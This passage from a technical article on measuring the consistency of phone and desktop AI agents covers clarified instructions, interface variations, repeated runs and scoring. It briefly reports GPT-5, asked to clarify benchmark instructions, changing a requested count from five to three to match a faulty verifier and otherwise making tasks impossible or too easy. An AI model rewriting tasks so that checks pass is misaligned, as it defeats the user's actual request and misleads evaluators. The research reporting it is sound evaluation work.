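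Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this on the desktop benchmark OSWorld. They gave GPT-5 each task's instruction, an opening screenshot and the verifier's code, and asked it to add any requirement that the verifier checked but the instruction left unclear. They then ran three agents three times on each task with the new instructions.

| Agent | Average success rate: original | Average success rate: clarified | pass^3: original | pass^3: clarified |
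|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

All three agents completed more tasks in all three runs, although Kimi's net gain of nine tasks was not statistically significant. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from unclear instructions. However, much of the rise in pass^3 reflects a higher average success rate, not less variation between runs. For GPT-5, the gap between the average success rate and pass^3 narrowed only from 12.2 to 10.5 percentage points. It narrowed from 9.0 to 5.8 for Claude and widened from 15.1 to 17.3 for Kimi.

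Some clarifications also changed the task itself. One task asked the agent to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table using data from Google Scholar. The new version included the address of LeCun's profile, so the agent no longer had to find it, and success went from 0% to 100%. Another request clearly asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but its faulty verifier accepted only three. GPT-5 therefore changed the number in the request to three, and success went from none of three runs to all three.

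The experiment also shows that a model can change a task while rewording it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand. Twenty made the task impossible, including one that asked for a darker image when the user wanted a brighter one. Five made it too easy, for example by giving the address of the web page the agent was supposed to find. The researchers looked for these errors mainly where success rates had changed sharply, so they may have missed subtler ones.

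### How older adults ask for help

Benchmark instructions are usually much more explicit than ordinary speech. For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people in China aged 59 to 84 about what they would like a phone agent to do. Without giving sample requests, the interviewers collected 249 usable requests for 20 apps. These averaged about 16 characters, compared with 88 for MobileWorld's instructions after translation into the same language. Some were indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." Others left out words or details needed to carry out the task.

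Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall score, 49.8%, but the scoring method probably explains part of why scores were so low. The best model completed 76% of the 130 tasks in live apps. On the other 119 tasks, the agent had to follow a path that a human had recorded, and no model exceeded 31%.

Zhan and colleagues then rewrote 100 of the requests as short, explicit instructions and ran two models on both versions. The table shows how many tasks each model completed on each version.

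| Kind of request | Number | AutoGLM | Qwen3-VL-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already clear | 18 | 5 → 9 | 3 → 7 |
| Hesitation or self-correction | 12 | 5 → 7 | 0 → 5 |
| Indirect | 19 | 6 → 12 | 5 → 9 |
| Unclear reference, such as "this number" | 13 | 5 → 10 | 5 → 7 |
| Missing details | 38 | 16 → 23 | 10 → 18 |
| All | 100 | 37 → 61 | 23 → 46 |

The overall gains of 24 and 23 percentage points are large and statistically significant. But success on the 18 requests that were already clear rose almost as much, by 4 requests (22 points) for each model. With so few requests this could be chance, or the rewriting may have helped in ways unrelated to the speech patterns the study examined. The study also compared older adults' speech with benchmark instructions, not with younger people's speech, so it doesn't show that these patterns are specific to older users.

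A rewrite that fills in a missing detail gives the agent new information, so the results also don't show that the two models fail on paraphrases a quarter of the time. The fairest paraphrases in the set are probably those of requests with hesitations, where the rewrite may only need to tidy the sentence, but the set has only 12 of these.

### Testing vague requests separately

Vague requests are worth testing because people make them, and an agent that works only with complete instructions may fail the users who most need help. Zhan and colleagues examined 63 of AutoGLM's failures and attributed 36 to misunderstanding the request or not recognising that the phone couldn't fulfil it. They attributed only two to errors in locating or carrying out an action on the screen. A test that uses only careful paraphrases could miss most of these problems.

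A vague request often has no single correct result, so success may depend on luck. A good agent might also ask a question, and a verifier that checks only for a finished note would count that as a failure. In AmbiBench, a language model therefore plays the user and answers the agent's questions from the list of facts. The agent Fairy, which can ask questions, completed 26.2% of the tasks with Incomplete instructions. When Sun and colleagues reran those completed tasks with its ability to ask turned off, it failed them all.

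Vague requests therefore belong in a separate test with its own score, where an agent can earn credit for asking a useful question. Some requests that look vague can stay in the paraphrase test. "Add this number to the blacklist" is clear if every run starts from a screen that shows only one phone number. Testers can also keep the style of a real request and add the missing details, as in "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it, so turn the media volume up to maximum."

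## Changing the interface while keeping the task the same

If a tester runs every paraphrase of a task on one phone with the same theme, data and opening screen, an agent might do well partly by remembering where the buttons are. The replay script from *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* is an extreme case, because it repeats recorded taps regardless of what is on the screen. The table compares the script with the models whose runs it copied.

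| Test | Model whose runs the script copied | Model's success rate | Script's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone, 96 of its 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

OSWorld and MobileWorld always start each task from the same state, while DigiWorld, the paper's own test, varies the apps' data, appearance and opening screen. On DigiWorld, the script succeeded only at simple navigation, such as logging out, where the button never moves.

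On the two fixed tests, the script also completes the same tasks every time, apart from small glitches in the tests, so its pass^k is about equal to its success rate for any k. It would still be useless to a phone owner whose contact list had grown since the recording. An AI model whose training included a test's screens may also rely partly on remembered positions, and a fixed interface would hide this.

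The script is also useful for judging what a variation can test. A dark theme usually leaves every button in place, so the script would pass a dark-theme test without reading the screen. An agent that scores equally in light and dark themes may therefore be reading both screens well or barely using either. Variations that move the buttons can distinguish between these two cases.

Testers can make most of the changes below with adb (Android Debug Bridge), a tool that sends commands from a computer to a phone or emulator.

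### Dark theme

A dark theme puts light text on a dark background in Android's own screens and in apps that support it. Appium, a tool for automating app tests, turns it on with the command `adb shell cmd uimode night yes`, which works on Android 10 and later. The words and positions normally stay the same, so this variation mainly tests whether the agent can recognise elements in unfamiliar colours and tell whether a switch is on or a button is greyed out. It tests almost nothing in an agent that reads only the accessibility tree, because the tree's text is much the same in both themes.

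Some apps display incorrectly in dark theme. Android Developers, Google's documentation for app makers, warns against text colours written into an app's code and icons that keep one colour in every theme. An app with these faults may show black text on a nearly black background, which a person couldn't read either. Android Developers' *AEP guideline* requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 between text or icons and their background (black on white has a ratio of 21:1). A tester can measure the ratio for the elements that a task needs and exclude variants that fall below 4.5:1.

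Android also rebuilds the open screen when the theme changes. The switch should therefore happen before the agent takes its first screenshot.

### Font and display size

Android has separate settings for the size of text and the size of everything on the screen. The command `adb shell settings put system font_scale 1.30` enlarges the text by 30%. Appetize's *Test Accessibility Font Sizes* lists the standard values as 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 and 1.30. Android 14 raised the maximum to 200% and made already large text grow proportionally less, according to Flutter's *Android 14 nonlinear font scaling enabled*. AndroidWorld's emulator runs Android 13, so it has neither change.

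With larger text, labels wrap onto a second line or get cut off, and buttons can move off the bottom of the screen, so the agent may have to scroll to find them. This variation therefore tests the agent's ability to search the interface as well as read it.

The command may also have no effect. CommonsWare's *Text Will Not Always Scale* (2023) warns that support for font scaling is far from universal. *UI Lens* (2026) collected screens from 11 Chinese commercial apps on 21 devices, but could include dark and large-text versions only where an app supported them. If an app ignores the setting, the agent sees the original screen again and appears robust without having been tested on a changed one. Comparing screenshots from before and after the command will catch this.

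Testers can change the display size with adb's window manager tool, which *Android Window Manager* describes as controlling a device's resolution and density. Android converts pixels to layout units by multiplying by 160 and dividing by the density. A Pixel 6 screen is 1,080 pixels wide with a density of 420, or about 411 units. The command `adb shell wm density 504` reduces that to about 343 units, so every button becomes 20% larger and less fits on the screen. The agent then has to locate its tap targets at a scale it may rarely have seen.

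### Tablet and landscape layouts

On a wide screen, many note apps show the list of notes beside the open note and move their menus from the bottom to the side. Positions an agent remembers from the phone layout no longer help, and a remembered sequence of steps may not help either, because two phone screens have become one. This variation therefore tests planning as well as grounding.

Google's resizable emulator can switch between a phone, an unfolded foldable phone and a tablet. *Emulator control for adaptive app development* (Orgiu, 2026) gives `adb emu resize-display 2` as the command for switching to a tablet, and `adb emu rotate` turns the device 90 degrees clockwise. Both commands return immediately, so the test software should wait for the new layout before taking a screenshot.

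AndroidWorld uses Android 13, but Android Developers' *Test on multiple screen sizes with the resizable emulator* tells users to install Android 14 or later. Comparing a resizable tablet with AndroidWorld's usual Pixel 6 would therefore change the Android version as well as the screen size. Testers can avoid this by running the phone condition on the resizable emulator too, or by creating a separate Android 13 tablet.

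Gong and colleagues compare an upright phone (1080×2400 pixels) with a sideways tablet (2560×1600). Size and orientation change together, so a lower score on the tablet could come from either. Also testing an upright tablet and a sideways phone would separate the two effects.

A new screen shape can also expose a fault in the software around the model. Some models give positions on a resized copy of the screenshot, which the software then converts into screen pixels. If the conversion assumes a phone's proportions, taps on a tablet will miss even when the model has chosen the right button. The tester can check for this by giving the software the correct position of one button in each layout and seeing whether the tap lands on it.

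### Interface language

Changing the phone's language replaces the labels and often changes the format of dates and numbers. Arabic and Hebrew also mirror the layout horizontally. If the request stays in English, the agent has to connect "save" with a German button marked "Speichern", or recognise the icon. For their Chinese condition, Gong and colleagues translated the request and left the phone unchanged, so that condition doesn't test a change of interface.

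Android Developers' *Localize your app* gives an adb shell command that restarts the emulator in Canadian French: `setprop persist.sys.locale fr-CA;stop;sleep 5;start`. The choice of emulator image may matter. Android Studio (2019) added start-up options for changing the language, but they did not yet work on images that include the Play Store, because the change required administrator rights.

An app without a French translation falls back to its default text. This can happen label by label, so a "French" screen may be half English. Real users see such screens too, so the variant is still fair, but the tester should record how much of the text changed, because otherwise an agent could appear to handle French when it had read mostly English.

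Android Developers' *Per-app language preferences* describes a setting, introduced in Android 13, that lets each app have its own language. A tester can use it to change the language of a note-taking app and leave the rest of the phone in English. The setting covers only apps whose makers have declared which languages they support.

### Stored content

AndroidWorld adds the files and contacts that a task needs, but a real phone also holds years of other data. DigiWorld has about ten data profiles for each app, and one profile may have 3 contacts while another has 50. A longer list tests whether the agent can find an item that is off screen, and similar names test whether it checks that it has the right one.

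The emulator keeps installed apps, settings and databases in one user-data file, according to Android Developers' *Start the emulator from the command line*. Its `-wipe-data` option is a poor way to switch between profiles because it also removes the installed apps. DigiWorld's software uses adb to copy a prepared database onto the emulator before each run.

New content can easily change the task. In DigiWorld, "find the most recent transaction" has a different answer under each profile. This helps prevent agents from succeeding with memorised answers, but one answer may be harder to find than another, so a difference in success doesn't prove that an agent is inconsistent. An invariance test should add only content that the task doesn't involve. For the groceries request, that could be fifty old notes, none of them called "groceries".

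### Starting screen

Changing the starting screen tests whether the agent identifies the current screen before it acts, and whether it can get from there to the screen it needs. For example, a person may ask for a new note while an old one is still open. An agent that doesn't notice could type "milk, eggs" into the old note.

Each DigiWorld app can open on any of about ten screens. For ordinary apps, the command `adb shell am start -n`, followed by the app and screen names, opens a specific screen. *how to start locale settings activity on android from command line* uses it to reach the language menu, which helps when an emulator is set to a language the team can't read. Apps can block this command for their inner screens, but a short script of taps can reach those screens instead.

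Many agents begin with an "open app" action. If this action always returns the app to its main screen, the variation has no effect, so the tester should look at the screen after the agent's first step.

### Checking each variant before the agent runs

After any of these changes, the task must still be possible, its data must be consistent, and the phone must not already be in the correct end state. The tester also needs to know how many steps the variant requires.

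DigiWorld has 15 apps and 387 task templates, such as "Send $50 to Alice" with the amount and name left open. Combining these with different details, data profiles, themes and starting screens gives over 3.2 million configurations. That is far too many for people to check by hand, so programs check them before any agent runs.

One program selects the data profiles that make a task possible. For example, a payment needs a large enough balance, and adding an address needs an account that hasn't reached its limit. A second program keeps the data coherent, so when a smart-home task needs a room, it fills in one that exists in the chosen profile. A third runs the task's verifier on the untouched phone and discards the configuration if the verifier already reports success.

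The same checks apply to the groceries note. If the fifty extra notes included one called "groceries" with the right text, an agent that did nothing would pass. If its text were different, the request for a new note with that name would be ambiguous.

DigiWorld's checks examine the apps' data, not the appearance of the screen. A configuration could pass all of them even if its theme made the save button unreadable. For a test with a few dozen variants, a person should also complete the task in each one. This shows that the button is visible and reachable, and it gives the number of steps, which DigiWorld's checks don't count.

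Extra steps make a task harder even for an agent that reads every screen perfectly. The groceries request takes seven actions on the original phone, including the last, which declares the task complete. Suppose large text and a different starting screen add three more. If an agent gets each action right 98% of the time and can't recover from errors, its success rate falls from 87% (0.98⁷) to 82% (0.98¹⁰). Users would notice that drop, but it isn't evidence about whether the agent can read large text.

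A fixed step limit makes the comparison worse. If a task requires seven steps on the original phone and ten on the variant, a limit of 14 lets the agent waste seven actions on the original but only four on the variant. The tester can instead set each variant's limit at twice the number of steps it requires, or give all variants the same generous limit.

### PRISM's five design principles

The paper behind DigiWorld groups its requirements for a good test under the name PRISM. Most of them bear directly on consistency:

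- **Privileged verification:** the test reads the app's internal state to decide whether a run succeeded.
- **Realistic environments:** the apps look and work like the ones people use.
- **Integrity-checked configurations:** programs confirm that each configuration is possible, coherent and not already complete.
- **Sandboxed execution:** the test uses no live services and can return to any chosen starting state.
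- **Multifactorial variability:** the data, appearance and starting state can each change independently.

Without a sandbox, an app might update itself between the light and dark runs, and the tester would blame the theme for the difference.

The DigiWorld paper rates ten existing tests against five principles, and none fully meets all five. AndroidWorld fully meets three and partly meets the other two, integrity checks and variability. The paper gives its own test full marks, but the mark for realism is debatable because DigiWorld's apps are imitations built for the test. OpenApps also uses purpose-built apps, and the paper gives it only partial credit for realism because those apps are simpler and don't copy real products. Purpose-built apps make it easy to change one thing at a time, while real apps such as Markor offer less control but contain the awkward layouts that users meet.

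### When the verifier causes the failure

A verifier that works on the original phone may reject correct results on a variant, which would make the agent look inconsistent. VenusBench-Mobile could have this problem because Gong and colleagues rely on a model judge for 90 of its 149 main tasks.

Some tasks ask the agent to find a particular page, such as the one for adding an expense. The judge compares the agent's final screenshot with a reference image. It is instructed to ignore details such as the clock and battery level, and to focus on "the core layout, visible widgets, and overall visual structure".

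A tablet changes these things. If the reference image came from a phone, the judge could follow its instructions and still reject the right page on a tablet. Gong and colleagues ran their main tasks on an upright phone in light mode, and their paper doesn't mention new reference images for the dark and tablet variants. They may have made some, or chosen base tasks that don't need them. But suppose 5 of the 20 base tasks used phone images and the judge rejected the tablet screens for all five. A perfect agent would then have a tablet score and a Stability Pass Rate of 75%.

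Colour changes can cause similar trouble. Another of the test's judges requires an erased part of a picture to be pure white, so if a dark theme also darkened a drawing app's canvas, an agent could erase the right object and still fail.

Changing the interface language can also break simple verifiers. A verifier that looks for an English label won't find it on a French screen, and one that checks for "1,250.50" may reject the German form "1.250,50". For tasks that require the agent to report information, DigiWorld's verifier accepts several formats for numbers, dates and durations. For tasks that require an action, it compares the app's database before and after the run, so the theme and screen size don't affect the result.

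The best safeguard is to repeat the hand check recommended for paraphrases, with one correct and one wrong result, under every interface condition. Tasks that depend on a reference image need a new one for each layout and theme.

A model judge needs many such trials. If it accepts 98% of correct screens in light mode but only 90% in dark mode, an agent that always succeeds will appear to do eight percentage points worse in dark mode. A judge that accepts more incorrect screens in dark mode can also hide a real drop in the agent's success rate.

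### One change at a time or several together

Changing one part of the interface at a time shows which change caused a repeated failure. Testing six variations this way takes only seven conditions, including the original interface.

Someone with poor eyesight may use large text and a dark theme together, and the combination can cause failures that neither change causes alone. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on the original phone, 90% with large text and 90% with a dark theme. If the two effects were independent, it would succeed about 85% of the time with both (0.95 × (0.90/0.95)²). A measured rate of 50% would reveal an interaction that testing each change separately would miss. For example, large text might push the save button out of view, and the agent might overlook the faint scroll bar on a dark screen.

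Testing every combination of six on-or-off changes takes 64 conditions. Software testers often use a shortcut called pairwise testing, which covers every pair of settings with far fewer. Six conditions are enough here:

| Condition | Dark theme | Large text | Tablet | French interface | Extra notes | Different starting screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | | | |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | |
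| 3 | Yes | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| 6 | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For any two changes, the table has a condition with both, a condition with neither, and conditions with each one alone. An agent that can't cope with large text in French will therefore face that combination in conditions 3 and 5. But a failure in condition 3 could come from any of its four changes or a combination of them. The tester then has to remove the changes one by one, repeating the runs each time, until the agent regularly succeeds.

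DigiWorld gets some of the benefits of both approaches by sampling from its combinations and comparing matched pairs. Two configurations in a pair might have the same payment, data and starting screen but different themes, so the difference in their success rates isolates the theme's effect. Averaging this difference over many pairs shows how much the theme matters across varied phones, rather than on one standard phone. This takes many runs, with 20 planned for each of the 387 templates, or 7,740 per model, which still covers only a tiny part of the more than 8,000 configurations per template.

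A small team should probably start with single changes, because their results are easier to interpret, and then add a few combinations its users are likely to have. For example, a team building an agent for older people should test large text and a larger display together, even if the agent passed each test separately.

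## Running the tests: resets, repeats and an unchanged control

Suppose an agent completes any task in 90% of runs, whatever the wording or interface. A tester runs each task once in each of five conditions: the original, a paraphrase, a translated request, a dark theme and a tablet layout. The chance that all five runs succeed is 0.9⁵, so the agent's Stability Pass Rate (SPR) will be about 59%. Readers would probably conclude that new wordings and layouts break the agent on two tasks in five, although these changes have no effect.

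To avoid this mistake, the tester should also run the original version five times as a control. The same agent succeeds in all five unchanged runs on about 59% of tasks, so the changes evidently did no harm. If the tablet layout had cut success to 60%, the score across the five conditions would be about 39% (0.9⁴ × 0.6), while the control score would still be 59%. The number of control runs must match the number of conditions, because an agent that sometimes fails is less likely to succeed every time as runs are added. The SPR formula that Gong and colleagues use takes one outcome from each variant, so the result is hard to interpret without this control.

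The tester has to repeat the variants as well as the original to find out which change caused the problem. With five runs per condition, the tester can compare the success rate in the dark theme with the rate on the original, for the whole test and, more roughly, for each task.

Agents vary enough between identical runs to make repeats necessary. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports three runs of an expense task. Qwen scored 0.80 on the first run and 0.10 on the third, while Gemini scored 0.10 on the first two and 0.70 on the third. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between repeats of the same set-up accounted for 53.9% of the variation in scores, more than all the differences between set-ups combined.

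If every original run takes place on Monday and every dark-theme run on Friday, a model update in between could look like an effect of the theme. Shuffling the order of the conditions and spreading each one across all the emulators prevents this.

### Why identical runs end differently

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, a fixed random seed can make the draws repeatable if the model's provider lets users set one.

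Even at temperature 0, the same input can produce different output. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of addition. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may be repeatable for one batch and still give a different result when the same request is processed in another. If two tokens are almost tied, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes.

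Batch-invariant software removes this cause by making each result independent of the other requests in the batch. Serving frameworks have begun to adopt it, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). A team that runs an open model on its own computers may be able to switch it on, but a team that uses a commercial service often can't, and should at least record the model version, temperature and time of each run.

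A one-word difference in an agent's output can change whether it completes a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two agent programs, ten times each on 500 coding tasks, both at temperature 0 and at the usual settings. At temperature 0, one agent's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The spread between runs was never smaller at temperature 0 than at the usual temperature. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then began to "search" for some code in one run and to "check" it in the other. In the "search" run, it looked in a single file and put the fix in the wrong place. In the "check" run, it searched the whole folder and solved the task. A phone agent's runs could diverge in the same way if it scrolls in one and taps in another.

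The phone can also cause differences between runs, for example when a screenshot is taken partway through an animation. The test software can wait until two screenshots in a row match, with a time limit for screens that never stop moving, and can turn off Android's animations in every condition. A fixed wait is riskier because two seconds may be enough on the original phone but too short for a tablet layout that takes longer to load, and the resulting failure will look like a problem with the layout.

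Servers also time out or refuse requests when busy. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists timeouts, retry rules and network delays among the causes of variation between runs. The tester should decide in advance which technical errors justify repeating a run, and apply that rule in every condition, whether or not the run succeeded. Repeating only the failures that look unlucky would inflate the score. Recording unfinished runs separately from wrong results also helps. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, 42% of set-up and task combinations had both finished and unfinished runs.

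Leftover data is easier to control. *MAS-Bench* (2025), a test of phone agents, saves a snapshot of a clean emulator, including its apps and settings, and restores it so that runs start from the same state. *GUITestScape* (2026), which tests whether agents can find faults in apps, restores the app's data and the relevant system settings before every run.

Restoring a snapshot can undo the interface change being tested. For example, if the tester saved the snapshot in the light theme, restoring it before a dark-theme run will turn the dark theme off. The tester therefore needs to save a separate snapshot for each interface condition or reapply the change after every reset. Restoring the emulator also doesn't reverse actions on a company's server, such as sending an email or placing an order. Apps that keep data online need test accounts that the tester can reset separately.

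A model judge can give different verdicts on the same screenshot. Suppose it accepts a correct result 97% of the time, with independent errors across runs. A perfect agent would then pass all five conditions on only 86% of tasks. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts for each result would raise this to almost 99%. Repeating the judgment won't help if the judge rejects a particular screen every time.

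The tester can measure the judge's inconsistency by saving the final screenshots and sending each one to the judge several times. Any disagreement among the verdicts comes from the judge, because the agent has already finished. This takes much less work than running the agent again.

### Making the agent deterministic

Removing the agent's randomness might make repeats unnecessary. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried removing it on the desktop test OSWorld with three small open models. They compared ordinary sampling with temperature 0 and batch-invariant software, running each task three times. In a further version, the model wrote a plan from the task and the opening screenshot, and every run reused that plan.

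| Agent | Average success: ordinary | Average success: deterministic | pass^3: ordinary | pass^3: deterministic | pass^3: deterministic with fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B in Agent S3 | 32.9% | 29.3% | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 25.9% | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% | 29.0% | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Without sampling, pass^3 (the chance that three runs all succeed) fell for Qwen and rose for the other two agents, and all three changes were statistically significant. Average success moved in the same direction as pass^3 for each agent, so much of the effect came from changes in the agents' ability to do the tasks rather than in their consistency. The fixed plan reversed most of Qwen's loss but also much of UI-TARS's gain.

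Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that an agent without randomness is less able to adapt to small changes on the screen. This may explain Qwen's result, but not why the other two improved. Coding agents show a similar split. Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0 cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% in one agent program, while Devstral-2 stayed at about 64%. A tester should therefore use the temperature that users will get, because temperature 0 may misrepresent the product. Some services don't offer the choice; GPT-5's required a temperature of 1.

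The deterministic agents also still got different results when they repeated a task. If both the agent and the desktop had been exactly repeatable, all three runs of a task would have ended the same way, and pass^3 would have equalled the average success rate. OpenCUA's pass^3 was 18.0%, and its average success rate was 25.9%. The remaining differences probably came from the computer and the websites it opened, such as pages loading at different speeds.

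Phones have the same problem. The clock in the corner may show 15:34 in one run and 15:35 in another, so even a deterministic model receives a slightly different screenshot.

If an agent behaves identically on every run, repeating a test can't show why an interface change made it fail. Suppose it always succeeds in the light theme and always fails in the dark one. The dark theme might be hard to read, or the model might have been so close to a different choice that any change in pixels would have changed its action. Repeating the two runs would give the same results either way. To tell these explanations apart, the tester needs to vary harmless details, such as the wallpaper or clock time, in both themes.

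### Changing the wallpaper, with a control

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested whether cosmetic changes to the desktop affect reliability. As a control, each of three stronger models did every task three times on the standard desktop. For the comparison, the researchers kept the first of those runs and added two new ones, each on a desktop with a different set of changes.

| Property | Standard desktop | First changed desktop | Second changed desktop |
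|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper | Jammy Jellyfish | Jammy Jellyfish | Optical Fibers |
| Cursor size | 24 pixels | 48 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Position of the dock | Left | Bottom | Right |
| Icon style | Yaru | Adwaita | Humanity |
| Time zone | Los Angeles | Tokyo | London |

The results show how much a tester could misread without the control:

| Model | Average success, standard desktop | pass^3, standard desktop | pass^3, with two changed desktops |
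|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Claude's score with the changed desktops is 14.5 percentage points below its average success, but the new icons and dock account for at most 5.5 of those points. The other 9.0 also appear on the standard desktop, because three successes are harder to achieve than one. Without the standard-desktop comparison, the whole gap could be mistaken for an effect of the cosmetic changes. For Kimi, those changes account for at most 0.2 of the 15.3 points.

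Only Claude's decline was statistically significant. GPT-5's fall of 3.8 points could be chance or a real effect. The design understates the effect, because one of the three runs in the comparison was on the standard desktop. Claude's average success fell by 2.7 points over all three runs, so it did about 4 points worse on the changed desktops than in the two standard runs they replaced.

The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show which one caused the damage. The time zone is also debatable as a cosmetic change. Tokyo is at least 16 hours ahead of Los Angeles, so the two computers often show different dates, which could matter in a task that involves "tomorrow". On a phone, it would be safer to keep the time zone fixed or test it separately.

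### How many runs to buy

A modest test might run 20 tasks five times each in five conditions, including the original, for a total of 500 runs. At five minutes per run, that takes about 42 hours on one emulator, or a little over 5 hours on eight. Five minutes is a reasonable starting guess because M3A averaged 3.9 minutes per AndroidWorld task, and resetting the phone adds time.

MAS-Bench runs several emulators side by side, each with its own connection and snapshot, so that one run can't alter another. The tester should check that the computer can handle the load, because if the emulators slow each other down, the agent will see more half-loaded screens.

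A test of this size can detect only large effects. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical spread between runs, detecting a two-point difference on their 500 coding tasks takes nine runs per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. Those run counts give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A single pass through 20 tasks is much noisier. If the agent has an 80% chance of completing each task, its score has a standard deviation of about 9 points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20)). By the same calculation, five repeats give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 16 points in one condition.

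Every variant is compared with the original, so running the original more often than each variant can make every comparison slightly more precise without adding runs. With 25 runs per task and four variants, a tester could run the original nine times and each variant four times. The variance of each comparison would then be proportional to 1/9 + 1/4 = 0.36, instead of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.40 with an equal split.

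A tester with the budget to double the size of the test can add tasks, conditions or repeats. The table compares these choices. Its last column gives the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) in the estimate of how much one variant lowers success across tasks of this kind. These figures assume a success rate of about 80% and an effect that varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

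| Plan | Tasks | Conditions | Repeats | Runs | Hours on eight emulators | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 20 | 5 | 5 | 500 | 5.2 | 6.6 points |
| More repeats | 20 | 5 | 10 | 1,000 | 10.4 | 5.2 points |
| More tasks | 40 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 10.4 | 4.7 points |
| More conditions | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 10.4 | 6.6 points |
| Many tasks, one run each | 100 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 5.2 | 5.9 points |

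With N tasks and n repeats, the standard error is √((0.15² + 2 × 0.16/n) / N). More repeats reduce only the error from run-to-run chance, while more tasks also average out the differences between tasks. Adding conditions doesn't make any comparison more precise, so it is worthwhile mainly when users have a phone set-up that the test doesn't cover.

The last plan gives a better estimate of the average effect than the starting plan for the same money. But with one run per condition, the tester can't tell whether a particular task really fails in the dark theme, or measure how reliably the agent repeats its successes. A developer who needs to fix individual failures should keep the repeats.

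*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* argues for spreading runs over varied configurations, because the goal is to measure how the agent performs across the range of realistic conditions, and many repeats on one phone set-up give a precise success rate only for that set-up. This argument is good for predicting success across a varied group of users, but weaker for finding out whether one change causes failures, which requires repeated runs with and without that change.

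In the paper's results, with three runs per configuration, success rates on the same task had a standard deviation of about 19 points across configurations. The paper attributes nearly all of this to chance and puts the real differences between configurations at about 5 points. Treating the raw differences as effects of the theme or data would therefore greatly exaggerate those effects.

A small team can combine the two approaches by testing many tasks with a few repeats, then retesting the suspicious ones. The second round needs fresh runs of both the original and the variant, because some tasks will look suspicious by chance. If an agent has an 80% chance of success in both themes, about 9 tasks in 100 will show five successes out of five in the light theme and three or fewer in the dark one. Combining the new runs with the old ones would bias the final result, so the tester should judge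 these tasks on the second round alone.

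## Scoring consistency

The results form a table with a row for each base task and a column for each condition. Each cell holds a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The average of all the cells is the overall success rate, but agents with the same average can differ greatly in how their successes are distributed across tasks and conditions.

### The Stability Pass Rate

Gong and colleagues define the Stability Pass Rate (SPR) as the share of base tasks that an agent completes under every condition:

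SPR = (1/M) × Σⱼ 1(Σₖ yⱼₖ = Kⱼ)

Here M is the number of base tasks, Kⱼ is the number of variants of task j (including the original), and yⱼₖ is 1 if the agent succeeds on variant k of that task. The function 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A task therefore counts only if the agent succeeds on every variant.

Suppose three agents each attempt ten tasks under five conditions, and each agent would get the same results if it repeated the test. Agent A completes the same six tasks under all five conditions and never completes the other four. Agent B completes every task under the first three conditions and none under the last two. Agent C also completes every task under three conditions, but a different three for each task, which uses all ten ways of choosing three conditions from five.

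| Agent | Original | Paraphrase | Translated request | Dark theme | Tablet | Average | SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |

A and C have the same success rate in every column, so distinguishing them requires a measure that tracks individual tasks. SPR does this, but B and C have the same SPR. Someone who only uses the light theme would be better off with B than with A, even though B's SPR is 0%.

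Real agents can show a similar contrast. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares agents that type commands with agents that operate web pages, using ten instances of each type of business task. The two kinds of agent had about the same overall success rate, but with GPT-5.4, the command-typing agent completed all ten instances for 45.5% of the task types, compared with 15.2% for the web agent. Instances of one type can differ in difficulty, so this is a less strict test of consistency than a set of paraphrases.

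### Why SPRs are hard to compare

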